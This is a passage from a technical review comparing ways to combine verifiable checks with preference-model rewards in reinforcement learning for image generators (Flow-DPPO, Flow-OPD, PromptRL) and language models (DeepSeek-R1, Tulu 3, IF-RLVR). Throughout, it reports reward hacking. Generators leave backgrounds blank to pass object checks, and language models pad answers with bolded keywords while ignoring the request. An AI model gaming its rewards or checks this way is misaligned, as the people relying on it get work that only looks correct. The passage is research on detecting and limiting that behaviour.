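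On balance, the measurements support Liu and colleagues' claim that the penalty can reduce damage at an equal score. The human votes on text agree with it, and the opposing claim has no published numbers. The late failures in the video experiments show that this protection can stop working even when the divergence looks stable. It is still unclear whether the penalty prevents missing backgrounds, because none of these experiments measured scenery in pictures made from GenEval prompts. The experiments also didn't vary the strength of the penalty while training on an object check and a preference score together, although in the four-output model combining the two safeguards works better than using either alone.

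## Image generation: what the mixture costs and how the rewards are combined

A generator trained on both an object check and preference scores usually improves less on the check than one trained on the check alone. Ping and colleagues measured this difference by training the same generators on the check alone and on the check plus three other scores. Each picture received all four rewards, so they mixed rewards per sample, whereas Liang and colleagues probably mixed them per prompt.

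### The same generators with and without preference rewards

Ping and colleagues used GenEval2, a harder 2025 successor to GenEval, as the verifiable reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scores 0.71 out of 1 on GenEval but only 22.8 out of 100 on GenEval2, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6. They generated 20,000 training prompts from the benchmark's template and tested on its 800 published prompts. The mixed runs added CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 with equal weights and used GDPO, which normalises each reward separately.

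The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO's update rule. The PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP values come from a separate set of prompts that were not used for training in any run. The last column gives the KL divergence from the original generator, in thousandths.

| Training reward | GenEval2 | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0.210 | 0.244 | 0 |
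| GenEval2 | 56.6 | 19.33 | 0.206 | 0.252 | 2.34 |
| All four | 39.9 | 22.07 | 0.349 | 0.273 | 3.81 |

The mixture costs 16.7 points on GenEval2 and keeps 62% of the gain that training on the check alone achieves.

The mixed run ended further from the original generator than the GenEval2 run, as it did with all five update rules for which Ping and colleagues report the distance. On this generator, then, the mixture does not work by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Preference rewards move the policy towards pictures that the original generator rarely produced, and so away from those on which preference models are most reliable.

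### Quality measures that are also rewards

The higher PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP values don't show that the mixed run avoided hacking, because the run trained on all three and successful reinforcement learning raises the rewards it trains on. The separate prompts show that the gain carries over to new requests, but the same three models scored those outputs too. In the four-output example, a policy that drew only stock templates would also get an excellent preference score.

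If PickScore is on the Bradley–Terry scale, its rise from 19.99 to 22.07 predicts that people would prefer the new pictures 89% of the time. But the policy has learned to score well on PickScore, and no one checked the prediction with human raters. The gains were larger on GenEval2's own test prompts, where PickScore rose by 4.09 compared with 2.08, and CLIP by 0.108 compared with 0.029. Some of the improvement therefore depends on the kind of prompt, though this could be harmless.

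The three scores are held-out measures for the run trained on GenEval2 alone, where PickScore fell by 0.66, HPSv2 barely changed and CLIP rose. The table can therefore show that training on GenEval2 alone did some damage, but not that the mixture reversed it. It would be more informative to train on GenEval2 and PickScore, then test with human raters or a different kind of measure, such as DeQA.

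Preference scores can also miss damage when they are not used in training. In *Flow-Map GRPO*, Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) trained generators that need only a few denoising steps. When they trained one of these, a MeanFlow model, on GenEval alone, its DeQA score fell from 4.17 to 3.21, indicating more distortion. Yet its PickScore rose slightly, from 21.63 to 21.82, and so did its ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores.

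Something similar may have happened in one of Ping and colleagues' experiments. Without a preference reward, they raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval2 score from 23.3 to between 87.6 and 91.6. With most update rules, PickScore on other prompts stayed within about 0.3 of its starting value. But image quality still dropped in their sample pictures, most clearly with the older update rules.

### When quality peaks, and how long the runs last

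Ping and colleagues trained FLUX.2-klein, a 9-billion-parameter image generator, on GenEval2 alone and tracked the three held-out scores throughout. The scores first rose and later fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with text. The rise suggests that learning to follow prompts initially improves pictures in general.

Comparing only the start and end of training would hide this peak. With Flow-GRPO's update rule, PickScore on other prompts had been falling but still ended at 20.84, above its starting value of 20.05. *Correlated Proxies* defines hacking by comparing the final policy with the original one, so this run would not count as hacking. The fall from the peak matters more for deciding when to stop training. The mixed runs have no comparable curve, because their quality scores are training rewards.

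The lower GenEval2 scores of the mixed runs could partly reflect shorter training or slower learning rather than a lower achievable score. The end-of-training scores are reported without step counts, and at least one pair of runs differed in length. On FLUX.2-klein, the mixed run of Flow-CPS, a baseline that uses a different sampling method, collapsed at epoch 480, whereas the run on GenEval2 alone continued past epoch 500. The collapse also shows that adding preference rewards doesn't guarantee stable training.

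### What a better update rule changes

Flow-DPPO, Ping and colleagues' own method, limits updates by the divergence between the old and new policies at each denoising step,

$$D=\frac{\|\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu$ are the two policies' predictions for the next picture and $\sigma$ is the noise in that step. It blocks an update only if $D$ is above a threshold and the update would move the policy further from the old one. Updates back towards the old policy always go through. In a test without this exception, training collapsed, because pictures beyond the threshold could no longer pull the policy back.

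The paper also proves a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the largest change at any step. The bound is on the training reward, so it holds even when that reward is misleading.

The next table gives GenEval2 scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium under six update rules. CPS is a sampling method that adds less excess noise to the unfinished picture. DiffusionNFT contrasts good and bad pictures after adding noise to them, so it does not need the probabilities of denoising steps. The last column gives PickScore on other prompts after training on GenEval2 alone, as a held-out measure.

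| Update rule | GenEval2 alone | All four rewards | Share of gain kept | PickScore after GenEval2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 39.9 | 62% | 19.33 |
| Flow-CPS | 74.8 | 44.6 | 52% | 19.94 |
| GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 47.8 | 48% | 19.94 |
| DiffusionNFT | 64.5 | 42.5 | 58% | 20.24 |
| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 48.1 | 54% | 20.45 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 84.1 | 51.6 | 55% | 20.50 |

Flow-DPPO with CPS reaches 51.6 in the mixed run, almost 12 points more than Flow-GRPO. But its better update rule also increases the gain from training on the check alone, so the mixed run still achieves only about half of that gain.

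Much of that shortfall may come from the weights. GDPO gives each reward the same spread within a group, and three of the four rewards concern appearance or agreement with the prompt. If these three were uncorrelated, their sum would vary $\sqrt{3}\approx1.7$ times as much as the GenEval2 reward, and if they always agreed, three times as much. They probably agree fairly often, so the GenEval2 reward has much less influence than "equal weights" suggests. Ping and colleagues didn't test other weights, so their results don't show how much of the shortfall comes from a real conflict between making pictures accurate and making them attractive.

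When the check is the only reward, the update rule also affects how much damage training does. On FLUX.2-klein, GRPO-Guard reached 82.8 on GenEval2, but its PickScore on other prompts fell from 20.05 to 18.45. Flow-DPPO reached 85.1, and its PickScore rose to 21.27. This supports the earlier finding that two runs can reach similar rewards with very different amounts of damage. It also shows that GRPO-Guard's correction does not reliably reduce damage, although it did in GRPO-Guard's own experiments.

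When training used each batch of pictures twice, Flow-DPPO continued to improve, while Flow-GRPO and Flow-CPS levelled off or got worse. Reusing pictures saves computation, but it also lets the policy optimise an imperfect reward further with the same number of pictures.

### A small KL penalty in a mixed run

Ping and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty helps when training already combines a check with preference scores. They compared three penalty strengths on FLUX.2-klein with all four rewards. A coefficient of 0.001 gave a higher final GenEval2 score than no penalty, and none of the rewards ended lower. They attribute this to the penalty limiting early hacking of PickScore and HPSv2, which left more room to improve on the check.

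The result agrees with the four-output model, in which a penalty and a second reward work well together. But the only evidence for less hacking is the training reward curves. The policy may have learned the easier rewards first, as happened with the length reward in GDPO's mathematics runs, without the pictures getting worse. The experiment therefore shows that a small penalty can improve the balance between rewards, but it doesn't show that the penalty protects image quality.

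### One reward for each prompt

Per-prompt mixing avoids reward weights by tagging each prompt with the name of its reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptRL*, trained FLUX.1-dev this way on GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore together. They normalised advantages separately for each reward type, so differences in scale did not matter.

| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
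|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each reward | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |
| One model, tagged prompts | 0.93 | 0.96 | 23.94 |

The single model's final scores on the training rewards are close to those of all three specialists, but Wang and colleagues report no measure of its quality outside those rewards. As in other per-prompt mixtures, no reward penalised a bare background on a GenEval prompt.

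PromptRL trains a language model to rewrite the prompts while also training the generator. For each prompt, the generator draws eight pictures, two from the original wording and six from rewritten versions. The varied wording makes the pictures more varied, so there are more differences to compare within each group. But the same reward trains both models, so the language model could learn wordings that help the generator satisfy the detector, as well as wordings that describe the scene better.

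Wang and colleagues measured a different kind of hacking in earlier methods, overfitting to the prompts. They had a language model rephrase the test prompts without changing their meaning. For Stable Diffusion 3 without reinforcement learning, the GenEval score rose from 0.58 to 0.63. For Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval, it fell from 0.92 to 0.81, so part of what that model had learned depended on the exact wording. The score for DiffusionNFT, which trains first on PickScore and later adds other rewards, fell from 0.88 to 0.77, so using several rewards did not prevent the overfitting.

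In this test, Wang and colleagues measured whether the objects were still correct. They did not measure whether the scenery came back, which would show whether a model draws bare scenes only when it recognises a GenEval prompt.

### Both kinds of mixing in one run

Li and colleagues combined per-sample and per-prompt mixing in their Flow-Map GRPO experiments. For prompts that asked for written text, the reward was

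$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{text}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{Pick}},$$

after normalising both scores. For all other prompts, it was PickScore alone. The preference score thus judged every picture, including those that had to pass the text check.

The two trained generators, MeanFlow and sCM, are both derived from a smaller version of FLUX.1. In the table, DeQA, ImageReward and the aesthetic score are held-out measures computed on DrawBench prompts.

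| Generator | Training reward | Text accuracy | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow | none | 0.35 | 4.17 | 0.39 | 5.54 |
| | text | 0.85 | 4.14 | 0.54 | 5.51 |
| | PickScore | – | 4.08 | 1.14 | 6.15 |
| | text and PickScore | 0.77 | 4.19 | 1.04 | 5.93 |
| sCM | none | 0.49 | 3.75 | 0.58 | 5.47 |
| | text | 0.89 | 3.78 | 0.35 | 5.40 |
| | PickScore | – | 4.23 | 1.26 | 6.04 |
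| | text and PickScore | 0.86 | 4.33 | 0.97 | 5.95 |

This is better evidence for mixing than the Flow-DPPO table, because none of the three quality measures was used as a reward. All three are higher after mixed training than after training on the text reward alone, though text accuracy is 8 points lower for MeanFlow and 3 points lower for sCM. DeQA, the measure most independent of PickScore, is even higher in the mixed runs than after training on PickScore alone. In MeanFlow, though, DeQA hardly changed under any of these rewards, so there was little distortion to prevent.

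ImageReward is less independent, since it also predicts human preference. Training on PickScore alone raised ImageReward the most, so we would expect it to rise in the mixed runs whether or not the pictures improved. The DrawBench prompts leave out the text prompts, where hacking would be most likely. Li and colleagues used a single random seed and a single pair of weights.

### Training specialists first

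Another way to avoid conflicts between rewards is to train a separate copy of the generator on each one and combine the copies afterwards. *Rewarded Soups* (2023) did this by averaging the copies' parameters,

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1,$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the copy trained on reward $i$. One can then change the balance between the rewards by changing the weights $\lambda_i$, without training again. The averaged model has no reward to climb, but it can inherit whatever hacks the copies learned.

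*Flow-OPD* uses such an average only as a starting point, then trains the merged generator, called the student, to imitate the specialists. At each denoising step as the student generates an image, the specialist for that kind of prompt makes its own prediction from the same noisy image. Training moves the student's prediction towards the specialist's, so the student learns from every step instead of from a single score at the end.

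A further specialist, trained on DeQA and PickScore, guides the student on all prompts to preserve image quality. For a given noisy picture, the student's training minimises

$$\|v-v_k\|^2+\lambda\,\|v-v_a\|^2,$$

where $v$ is the student's prediction, $v_k$ that of the specialist for the task and $v_a$ that of the quality specialist. The minimum is at $v=(v_k+\lambda v_a)/(1+\lambda)$, a weighted average of the two. This gives training a fixed target, whereas a reward can keep pushing the policy in the same direction. Longer imitation should therefore carry less risk of over-optimisation than longer reinforcement learning, provided that the specialists stopped in time. This is an inference from the formula, and the paper doesn't test it with long runs.

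The scores below are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The baseline trained on all the rewards together with Flow-GRPO.

| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | DeQA | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 21.64 |
| GenEval specialist | 0.94 | 0.65 | 4.01 | 21.53 |
| Text specialist | 0.64 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 21.69 |
| PickScore specialist | 0.51 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 23.19 |
| Mixed rewards | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4.33 | 21.84 |
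| Mixed rewards from merged weights | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.18 | 21.87 |
| Flow-OPD from merged weights | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.31 | 23.05 |

The Flow-OPD student nearly matches each specialist on that specialist's task, while the mixed-reward baseline loses about two thirds of the gain on GenEval. But this comparison probably overstates the student's advantage. The paper describes the baseline as trained on a mixture of GenEval, text and PickScore, yet the baseline's GenEval and text scores are identical to those of a run that also trained on DeQA. The run without DeQA reached 0.82 on GenEval and 0.86 on text. The student also benefited from the training that produced the specialists, which the baseline did not.

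### Whether the mixed models were hacked

*Flow-OPD* reports scores for both the mixed run and the student on metrics that were not used as training rewards. ImageReward rose from 1.02 before training to 1.23 in the mixed run and 1.36 in the student, and HPSv2.1 rose from 0.298 to 0.310 in the mixed run and 0.330 in the student. Without the quality specialist, the student reached only 1.26 on ImageReward and 0.300 on HPSv2.1, so that specialist accounts for much of the student's lead over the mixed run.

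The mixed run looks weaker on a second object test, T2I-CompBench++, for which the paper reports scores on seven skills, including colour, shape, counting and position in three-dimensional space. The mixed run improved on counting, from 0.593 to 0.639, but got slightly worse on four of the seven. When training on the mixed rewards began from a model that already combined the specialists' skills, it lowered six of the seven scores. The Flow-OPD student improved on all seven.

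The mixed run gained 10 points on GenEval without a comparable improvement in similar tasks, which is the clearest measured sign of verifier hacking in any of these mixed runs. The problem doesn't show up in its preference scores, because a picture can be attractive and still show the wrong arrangement of objects. The losses are small, though, and the paper gives no error margins for them. The paper also includes pictures in which ordinary GRPO repeats monotonous backgrounds, but it doesn't count how often this happens.

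The following table compares the gains from joint training with the gains from training on the check alone. The share kept is the first gain divided by the second.

| Experiment | Check | Share of gain kept | Measures outside the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues, Flow-DPPO with CPS | GenEval2 | 55% | none |
| Wang and colleagues, tagged prompts | GenEval | 87% | none |
| Li and colleagues, MeanFlow | text | 84% | image quality on other prompts |
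| Li and colleagues, sCM | text | 93% | image quality on other prompts |
| *Flow-OPD*, mixed rewards | GenEval | 32% | image quality and other object tasks |
| *Flow-OPD*, student | GenEval | 97% | image quality and other object tasks |

The experiments used different generators and checks, so small differences between their results mean little. The check's weight alone does not explain the large differences. In *Flow-OPD*, the mixed run gave GenEval a larger share than text or PickScore, but kept a smaller part of the gain on GenEval than on the other two.

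A small loss in score is not necessarily a good sign. If the generator earns its last few points on an object check by leaving out the background, a mixture that restores the background has to lose those points. The loss with tagged prompts may be small partly because no other reward opposes the check on its own prompts, even when the generator exploits it. Comparing mixtures by their final scores therefore favours those that protect the pictures least.

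### A preference reward or a better anchor

A preference reward is useful only if it protects quality better than simpler safeguards do. *DualHeads* (Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues, 2026) includes results that allow a rough comparison on measures outside the rewards. One method in its table, REST, trained an eight-step generator on GenEval and PickScore together. The generator scored 0.94 on GenEval, 1.05 on ImageReward and 5.67 on aesthetics.

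Methods without a preference reward did about as well on ImageReward. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty scored 0.95 on GenEval and 1.03 on ImageReward, though its aesthetic score was only 5.25. TDM-R1, which keeps a four-step generator close to the slower model it came from, scored 0.92 on GenEval and 1.11 on ImageReward, with an aesthetic score of 5.42. These results come from different papers and generators, but they don't suggest that a preference reward maintains ImageReward scores better than a good constraint that keeps the generator close to a reference model.

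DualHeads uses reference pictures as the anchor. It trains one classifier to recognise high-reward pictures and another to tell reference pictures from generated ones, and the generator learns to satisfy both. With pictures from the original generator as references, it scored 0.90 on GenEval and 1.01 on ImageReward. In the sample pictures, it often placed objects in a fitting scene, such as a ski in snow, where other methods drew them on plain backgrounds.

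The choice of reference pictures affected the GenEval score as well as style. When the references were more photographic images from Google's Nano Banana, the score dropped from 0.90 to 0.73, though text accuracy stayed at 0.92. Training toward reference pictures can therefore conflict with the verifiable reward, just as training on a preference reward can.

Guidance had an even larger effect with AWM, one of the methods that Zhu and colleagues compared. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained with AWM on text accuracy alone, with and without classifier-free guidance. Text accuracy was almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.97, but ImageReward was 0.96 with guidance and −0.64 without it. Comparisons between a mixture and a single reward therefore need to use the same guidance setting for both. Otherwise, the difference in quality may have little to do with the second reward.

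## DeepSeek-R1: a preference reward used only at the end of training

Most of the image experiments used the preference reward throughout training. DeepSeek instead trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on rule-based rewards and added preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, because it had found that using them for more steps may lead to reward hacking.

### The pipeline

R1-Zero, the earlier version, trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards alone. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, so the rules scored about 5.3 million answers in total. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. All the mathematics problems in the training set came from competitions before 2023, so the gain probably reflects real skill. But the model remained weak at writing and open-ended questions, which the rules did not cover.

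DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning with only rule-based rewards. Next, it collected about 600,000 reasoning answers from the resulting model, leaving out those that were wrong or hard to read. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set. The last stage was 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, with general prompts and preference rewards used only in the final 400 steps.

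The reward formula for this stage in *DeepSeek-R1* is a sum:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}.$$

R1 mixes its main rewards per prompt rather than per sample, because the first two terms of its reward never apply to the same prompt. The third term, a rule about language, applies to every prompt. General prompts also get a format check, but no rule checks whether an appealing answer is true.

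### The reward models

DeepSeek's previous model, V3, was already trained with both kinds of reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to score responses where possible and a learned reward model for the rest, including creative writing. R1 has separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and one of them scores the responses to each general prompt.

The helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order to average out any position bias, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. Preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, so the reward model could not simply learn to favour longer answers. It scores only the final summary, which keeps its scoring of style from interfering with the reasoning. The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with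 answers labelled safe or unsafe, and it scores the whole response, including the reasoning.

These precautions address known biases, but keeping only comparisons with a clear winner may have introduced a weakness. During reinforcement learning, the helpfulness reward model ranks 16 answers from the same policy. These answers are often close in quality, and GRPO amplifies small differences in their scores. The policy's training may therefore depend heavily on close comparisons, which the reward model's training set left out. This is an inference from the method, not a measured result.

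### The evidence for hacking

The evidence for the 400-step limit is a training curve in the paper's supplement. During training with the helpfulness reward model, the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. DeepSeek's explanation is that exploiting the reward model's biases can lower performance on complex reasoning.

DeepSeek does not say whether the rule-based rewards were active in that run. If they were, the preference reward damaged the model's programming ability even while another reward was supporting it. If they weren't, the model may have lost the skill because training no longer rewarded it.

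Codeforces also measures programming, not helpfulness. The fall shows that training did some harm, but not that answers to general questions got worse, which is what hacking a helpfulness reward would mean. Human ratings of those answers during the same run would have tested this directly. DeepSeek reports no comparison of different lengths for the preference phase, such as 200, 400 and 800 steps, so the choice of 400 is a cautious limit rather than a measured optimum.

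The preference-reward phase was short. If the second stage kept 32 questions per step, the phase's 400 steps covered 12,800 questions, some of them reasoning questions. The phase therefore used fewer than a fifth of DeepSeek's 66,000 general questions. The KL penalty probably had little effect, since its coefficient was only 0.001 in the first stage and the second stage kept most of the same settings. In the idealised model, that coefficient would allow $s$ to reach 1,000.

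### What the last stage changed

The table shows scores before and after both stages of reinforcement learning. ArenaHard and AlpacaEval are benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model judges answers to open-ended requests.

| Benchmark | Before first stage | After first stage (rules only) | Before last stage | After last stage (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
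| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

The last stage raised scores on the two preference benchmarks by 17 and 25 points, most likely because of the preference rewards, since training on rule-based rewards alone hardly changed those scores overall. The Codeforces rating also rose, but the paper gives no scores for step 1,300, when the preference phase began. The rule-based rewards could have raised the rating above its final 2029 by then, and the last 400 steps could have lowered it.

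ArenaHard is only partly independent of R1's training. DeepSeek-V3 judged the reward model's training pairs with ArenaHard's judging prompt, and both the reward model and the benchmark's judge score only the final summary. Human votes are more independent. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place in January 2025 in a ranking that corrects for style. Reward hacking had therefore not badly damaged its answers by the end of training.

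Even so, good final scores don't prove that training stopped before over-optimisation began, because in Gao and colleagues' curve, quality falls only slowly just after the peak. Votes on versions of the model from several points in the last 400 steps would show whether helpfulness was still rising.

### A rule for readable reasoning

To reduce the mixing of languages, DeepSeek added a separate reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, language consistency declined steadily without this reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered programming scores slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

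The language reward thus reflects a human preference without using a preference model. It can't rise above 1, so the policy can't increase it further once the reasoning is all in one language. Unlike the helpfulness reward, it applies to the prompts where the problem appears. But a rule like this can correct a flaw only after someone has noticed it and found a way to count it.

GRPO's normalisation may explain part of the drop in programming performance. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct and only one contains a foreign word. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here, so that answer gets an advantage of about −3.9, the same as a wrong answer would get among 15 correct ones. In programming, where English terms are hard to avoid, this could discourage useful reasoning in other languages.

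### Adding the scores on the same prompt

Shortly before R1, *Tulu 3* (2024) reported a test of per-sample mixing on the open language model of the same name. The model learned from preference pairs first and from verifiable rewards last, the reverse of R1's order. In the verifiable stage, a correct answer earned 10 and a wrong one 0. The researchers tried adding a reward model's score to this reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with six strengths of KL penalty. The verifiable reward alone gave better results on GSM8K. The added scores made the results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks, and the researchers advise against using them.

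A final answer covers most of what one wants from a school mathematics problem, so the preference score had little to correct. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) likewise found that simply combining the two scores performs poorly on reasoning tasks and often makes training unstable. By contrast, in *VerIF* (2025), which concerns following instructions, removing either the code checks or the language-model judge lowered the results. About 78% of the requirements in its training data were of a kind its code did not check. With the judge alone, the training reward rose more, possibly because the judge was easier to hack. These results fit the idea that a learned score helps most when the automatic check covers little of the goal.

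*Tulu 3* also used the reward model in a safer way, to initialize the critic. Its training method needs a critic, as Liang and colleagues' does, and starting from the reward model worked best. The critic mainly supplies the baseline, so its errors can disturb training but don't give the policy a new score to exploit.

Over-optimisation occurred even with verifiable rewards alone. As the researchers weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and the average benchmark score usually fell. They tested saved versions every 40 to 100 steps and released versions from before the end of each run. Some runs of the smaller model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, but those versions tended to do worse on other benchmarks, and the released one scored 87.6%. This early stopping depends on benchmark scores rather than a fixed number of steps, but it misses any damage the benchmarks don't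 measure.

### Schedules in later training reports

Several later projects use only verifiable rewards. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes reward rules for format, mathematics, instructions, code and tool use. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that responses to every training prompt could be checked automatically, so training did not need a reward model whose noise could dominate the updates. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses a single stage of training with verifiable rewards for chat and safety as well as mathematics and code.

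The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) combines rules with language-model judges that compare each response with a reference answer. These judges are more flexible than rules, but the reference answer still gives them a fixed standard, which a preference model lacks.

Alibaba's Qwen3 follows R1's order more closely. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its largest model first trained for 170 steps on problems with a verifier, which raised its AIME score from 70.1 to 85.1. Fine-tuning then taught it to answer with or without long reasoning. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task. Answers were scored by rules on some tasks, by comparison with a reference answer on others, and by preference on open-ended questions. The table shows how the 32-billion-parameter version's scores with long reasoning changed during training. LiveCodeBench tests programming.

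| Benchmark | After reasoning stage | After fine-tuning | After general stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

Qwen's preference score rises while its programming gets worse, as in DeepSeek's curve. But part of Qwen's decline came from fine-tuning, which has no reward to hack. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakens specialised skills, and it accepted this loss. The same effect could explain some of the fall on Codeforces that DeepSeek attributes to reward hacking.

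*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) uses the same order for models that write weather reports, training them first on a reward for accurate answers to weather questions and then on a judge's score for the reports. The researchers used 125 held-out questions to choose when to switch, which was after 44 steps for one model and 24 for the other. Choosing the switch this way protects accuracy at the start of the second stage, but it doesn't determine how long the models can safely train on the judge's score.

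### What a schedule can and cannot do

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, suggests that preference rewards were feasible only once the model's reasoning was solid. DeepSeek's own reason concerns the length of training with them, not the order. The idealised model supports DeepSeek's reason. If a verifier $v$ and a preference score $p$ both apply to a prompt, with total training $s_v$ and $s_p$, the result is

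$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{s_v v(y)+s_p p(y)},$$

whichever came first. A short preference phase at the end is then equivalent to a small preference weight throughout. In real training, order can still matter, because later updates may undo what the model learned earlier.

In the giraffe example, a schedule with roughly R1's proportions would spend thirteen units of $s$ on the object check alone, then four on both rewards. The stock-template hack would stay very rare, but the other hack, blank backgrounds, would make up 82% of pictures, only slightly less than the 87% before the preference score was added. A late preference reward therefore suits mathematics better than images, where hacking of the verifier can set in before the preference reward is added. DeepSeek used the language rule and filtered the fine-tuning examples, rather than relying on the preference reward, to repair the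 reasoning that rules had made hard to read.

Stopping training early can avoid over-optimisation, but it does not delay the point at which over-optimisation begins. That point depends on the rewards, the starting policy and the size of the updates, so 400 steps could be too many with a new reward model or a higher learning rate. DeepSeek acknowledges that it trained for only hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable reward, and it regards longer reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem. Training safely for longer would require a reward that stays accurate for longer, for example from a preference model that researchers correct as training exposes its flaws.

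## Instructions, writing and mathematics: letting the verifier limit the preference score

DeepSeek limited the damage from its preference reward by using it for only a few hundred steps. A preference reward can also be used for a whole run if the verifier's result determines how much it counts. Several language-model projects in instruction following, creative writing and mathematics have weighted the preference reward this way instead of simply adding the two rewards.

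### Constraints that crowd out the request

Users often attach constraints to a request, such as a word limit or a keyword to use twice, and a short program can check many of them. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train language models with such checks as the reward, and they call this method IF-RLVR. They took requests from Tülu 3's training data, added one or more constraints to each, and rewarded the model for each constraint its answer met. They tested the models on IFEval, the usual benchmark, which has 25 kinds of constraint, and on their own benchmark, IFBench, which has 58 kinds not seen in training.

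The models learned to meet the constraints while neglecting the request. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words and a list of keywords. An over-optimised model repeated the keywords in bold, which the check rewarded, and left out the rest of what the prompt asked for. When GPT-4.1 judged answers against the request alone, it rated the trained model below the model it was trained from.

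Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in newer models. When a prompt required exactly five numbers in an explanation, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Three judge models gave this an average of 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint. A small model that the researchers had trained on constraints alone answered only "config" when asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. They also compared three pairs of open OLMo 3 models, from before and after reinforcement learning. In each pair, the later version met more constraints but answered the requests less well. Its training also covered other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

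### A bonus with a threshold

Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference model to judge whether the response answers the prompt. Their rule uses its score $S$ only if the constraint reward $V$ is above zero:

$$F = \begin{cases} V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7,\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the average score that this preference model gives. An answer that scores 15 earns the same bonus as one that scores 7.1, so the policy gains nothing by raising scores further above 7.

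If a prompt has one constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that meets it earns 2, a poor answer that meets it earns 0.5, and an answer that breaks it earns 0, so no failing answer can outrank a passing one. With several constraints, a failing answer can outrank a passing one, because $V$ is a sum and an answer that meets only some of the constraints also qualifies for the bonus. A good answer earns 1.5 points more than a poor one that meets the same number of constraints, provided they meet at least one. A good answer that meets two constraints out of three earns 3, while a string of keywords that meets all three earns 2.5. With five constraints, a good answer that meets three earns 4, and a string of keywords that meets all five earns 4.5.

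The table gives the scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, with AlpacaEval 2 as the measure of general quality.

| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference model restored 10.3 of the 12.2 points of general quality that had been lost, but the mixed model kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Shorter training may explain some of that difference, since the mixed run stopped after 1,100 steps and a typical run on constraints alone took 2,000. AlpacaEval 2 also adds no constraints to its prompts, so its score shows that the mixed model still answers ordinary requests well, but not whether it prints keywords when it sees a constraint. The researchers could have tested this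 by judging the mixed model's answers to constrained prompts, as they did for the other two models.

### Likelihood in place of a preference model

Yoon and colleagues object that a preference model or a language-model judge takes up memory and computing time during training. Their alternative, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), uses the reference model, which is already in memory for the KL penalty.

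They start from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$p(y\mid x,c) \propto p(c\mid y,x)\;p(y\mid x).$$

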